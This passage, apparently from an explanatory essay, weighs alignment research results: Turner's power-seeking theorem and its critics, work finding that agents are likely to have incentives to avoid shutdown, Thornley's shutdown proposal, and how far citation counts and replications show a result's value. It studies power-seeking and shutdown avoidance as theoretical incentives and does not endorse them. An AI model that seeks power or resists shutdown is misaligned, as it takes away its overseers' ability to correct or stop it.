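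The paper defines power as an agent's average ability to get what it wants across many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of two options is worth 2/3 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4. The theorem needs its assumptions about symmetry because this definition doesn't by itself make seeking power optimal. An appendix gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to one with power 2/3, but the first action isn't more likely to be optimal.

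Critics objected mainly that training doesn't pick a reward function at random and that trained systems don't follow optimal policies. Turner came to agree that the second objection was serious. In 2022 he argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose goal is to get reward. He later wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the NeurIPS paper, because it might mislead people into thinking optimal policies are a good guide to what trained systems will do.

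Others tried to close the gap. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes results for policies that are only nearly optimal. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and found that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is still likely to have an incentive to avoid shutdown in new situations. Whether real training satisfies those assumptions is an empirical question.

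Nobody has found an error that undermines the theorem, and it passed review at a leading conference. But even if a result about optimal policies is true, it can lose most of its relevance if people stop expecting AI systems to follow such policies. Turner's doubts count for more than most criticism because he had a strong reason to defend the paper.

### Citations and later use

Attention is a poor measure of which results will last. The forum version of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* had 438 points and 103 comments in June 2026 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong. At least twenty later posts and comments link to it, but three of these are conference announcements, one advertises a hackathon and several are explainers. In May 2026 LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page showed 158 points each for Yudkowsky's main defence of coherence arguments and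 the post that attacks them, though the attack had more comments, 136 against 84.

A more informative question is what later work would lose if the earlier result were wrong. The papers that use functional decision theory mostly restate it or compare it with its rivals, so they would be little affected. The 2026 extension of the world-model theorem would lose its starting point, and MIRI's tiling results would no longer be supported because they are based on logical induction. Thornley's shutdown proposal would be much less attractive if a theorem did show that agents with incomplete preferences are bound to lose out.

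The follow-up studies on belief states are stronger evidence than any of these, because the researchers measured the predicted structure again in new networks instead of relying on the first experiment. But few of these studies are independent. Shai and Riechers, who founded a research organization called Simplex, co-wrote both the 2026 paper on factored representations and the one on open language models. Simplex also supported Levinson's search. A replication by a group with no connection to Simplex would add more evidence than another paper from the same people.

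A result can be highly cited because readers misunderstand it. The good regulator theorem, for example, was influential for half a century, largely because readers thought it proved something it didn't.
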